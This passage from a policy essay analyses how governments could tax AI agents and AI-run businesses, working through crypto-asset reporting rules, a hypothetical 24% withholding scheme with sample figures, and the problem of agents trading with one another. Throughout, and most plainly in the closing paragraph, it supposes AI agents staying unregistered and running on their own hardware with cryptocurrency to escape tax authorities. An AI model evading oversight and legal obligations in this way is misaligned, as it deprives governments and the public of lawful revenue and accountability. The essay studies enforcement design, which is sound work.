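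The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework is meant to stop people from avoiding reporting by using a foreign crypto exchange. Exchanges must identify their customers, including the humans who control a corporate customer, and governments then share the information with each other. The EU and many other countries began collecting it in 2026 and plan to start sharing it in 2027. The United States plans to join later.

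Neither system covers everything an agent might earn. If a customer's wallet pays an agent's wallet directly, no exchange may be involved. An exchange working under the OECD's rules has to report how much a customer sends to outside wallets, but it can't see what happens to the money afterward. The record usually resumes when someone changes the cryptocurrency into dollars, which the translation agent would have to do if its suppliers accepted only dollars.

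### Making customers withhold

A state that can't find a seller can take the tax from the payment. Suppose Congress extended the existing 24% withholding rule, for recipients who give no taxpayer number, to everything a business buys from an unregistered AI agent or AI-run firm. If the translation business stayed unregistered and all its customers obeyed the rule, they would withhold

0.24 × $1,000,000 = $240,000.

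Without registering, the business would receive $760,000 of its $1,000,000 in revenue and spend $900,000, so its $100,000 profit would become a $140,000 loss. If it registered, it would receive the whole $1,000,000, pay $21,000 in tax and keep $79,000. It could reclaim the $240,000 withheld only by filing a return, which would require it to register anyway.

The rule can work even if many customers ignore it. Customers who account for a share *s* of revenue withhold 0.24 × *s* × $1,000,000, which is more than the $21,000 of profit tax when *s* is above 8.75%. The business would therefore save money by registering even if nine-tenths of its revenue came from customers who ignored the rule. A business with a 40% margin would owe more profit tax, so more than 35% of its revenue would have to come from customers who withhold. A seller might also give a false number, so payers would need a quick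 way to check it, which the IRS already offers for some payments.

Broad withholding is unpopular, though. In 1982 Congress ordered banks and companies to withhold 10% from interest and dividends, then repealed the order in 1983 after banks organized a letter-writing campaign. In 2006 it ordered governments to withhold 3% from payments to contractors, then repealed that in 2011 before it took effect. The 24% rule has probably lasted because honest businesses can avoid it by giving a taxpayer number. A rule for AI sellers would have the same advantage if registering were cheap and quick.

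Withholding would also miss foreign customers, because Congress can't make a client in Germany withhold American tax. If 95% of the translation business's revenue came from abroad, American customers would withhold only $12,000, so staying unregistered would be cheaper than paying $21,000. Countries could solve this by withholding for each other, but they would have to agree on how to divide the money.

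Private buyers are another problem, because somebody who pays $20 for a translated letter won't fill in a tax form. Card processors can withhold the tax for them, but not if they pay in cryptocurrency. A government could reward buyers for helping, as São Paulo did when it offered shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets for requesting receipts in their own names. Joana Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, found that this raised the revenue retailers reported by at least 21% over four years. But an online agent can move out of a state more easily than a shop can.

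The withholding rule is weakest when agents trade with one another. If an unregistered translation agent hires an unregistered proofreading agent, the payer is as hard to find as the seller, so officials cannot fine it for failing to withhold tax. The agents still need computing, so a tax on tokens, refundable to registered agents, would give them a reason to register. An agent that ran on its own hardware and dealt only in cryptocurrency could escape both charges, but it could not trade with customers or suppliers who insist on knowing who they are dealing with.
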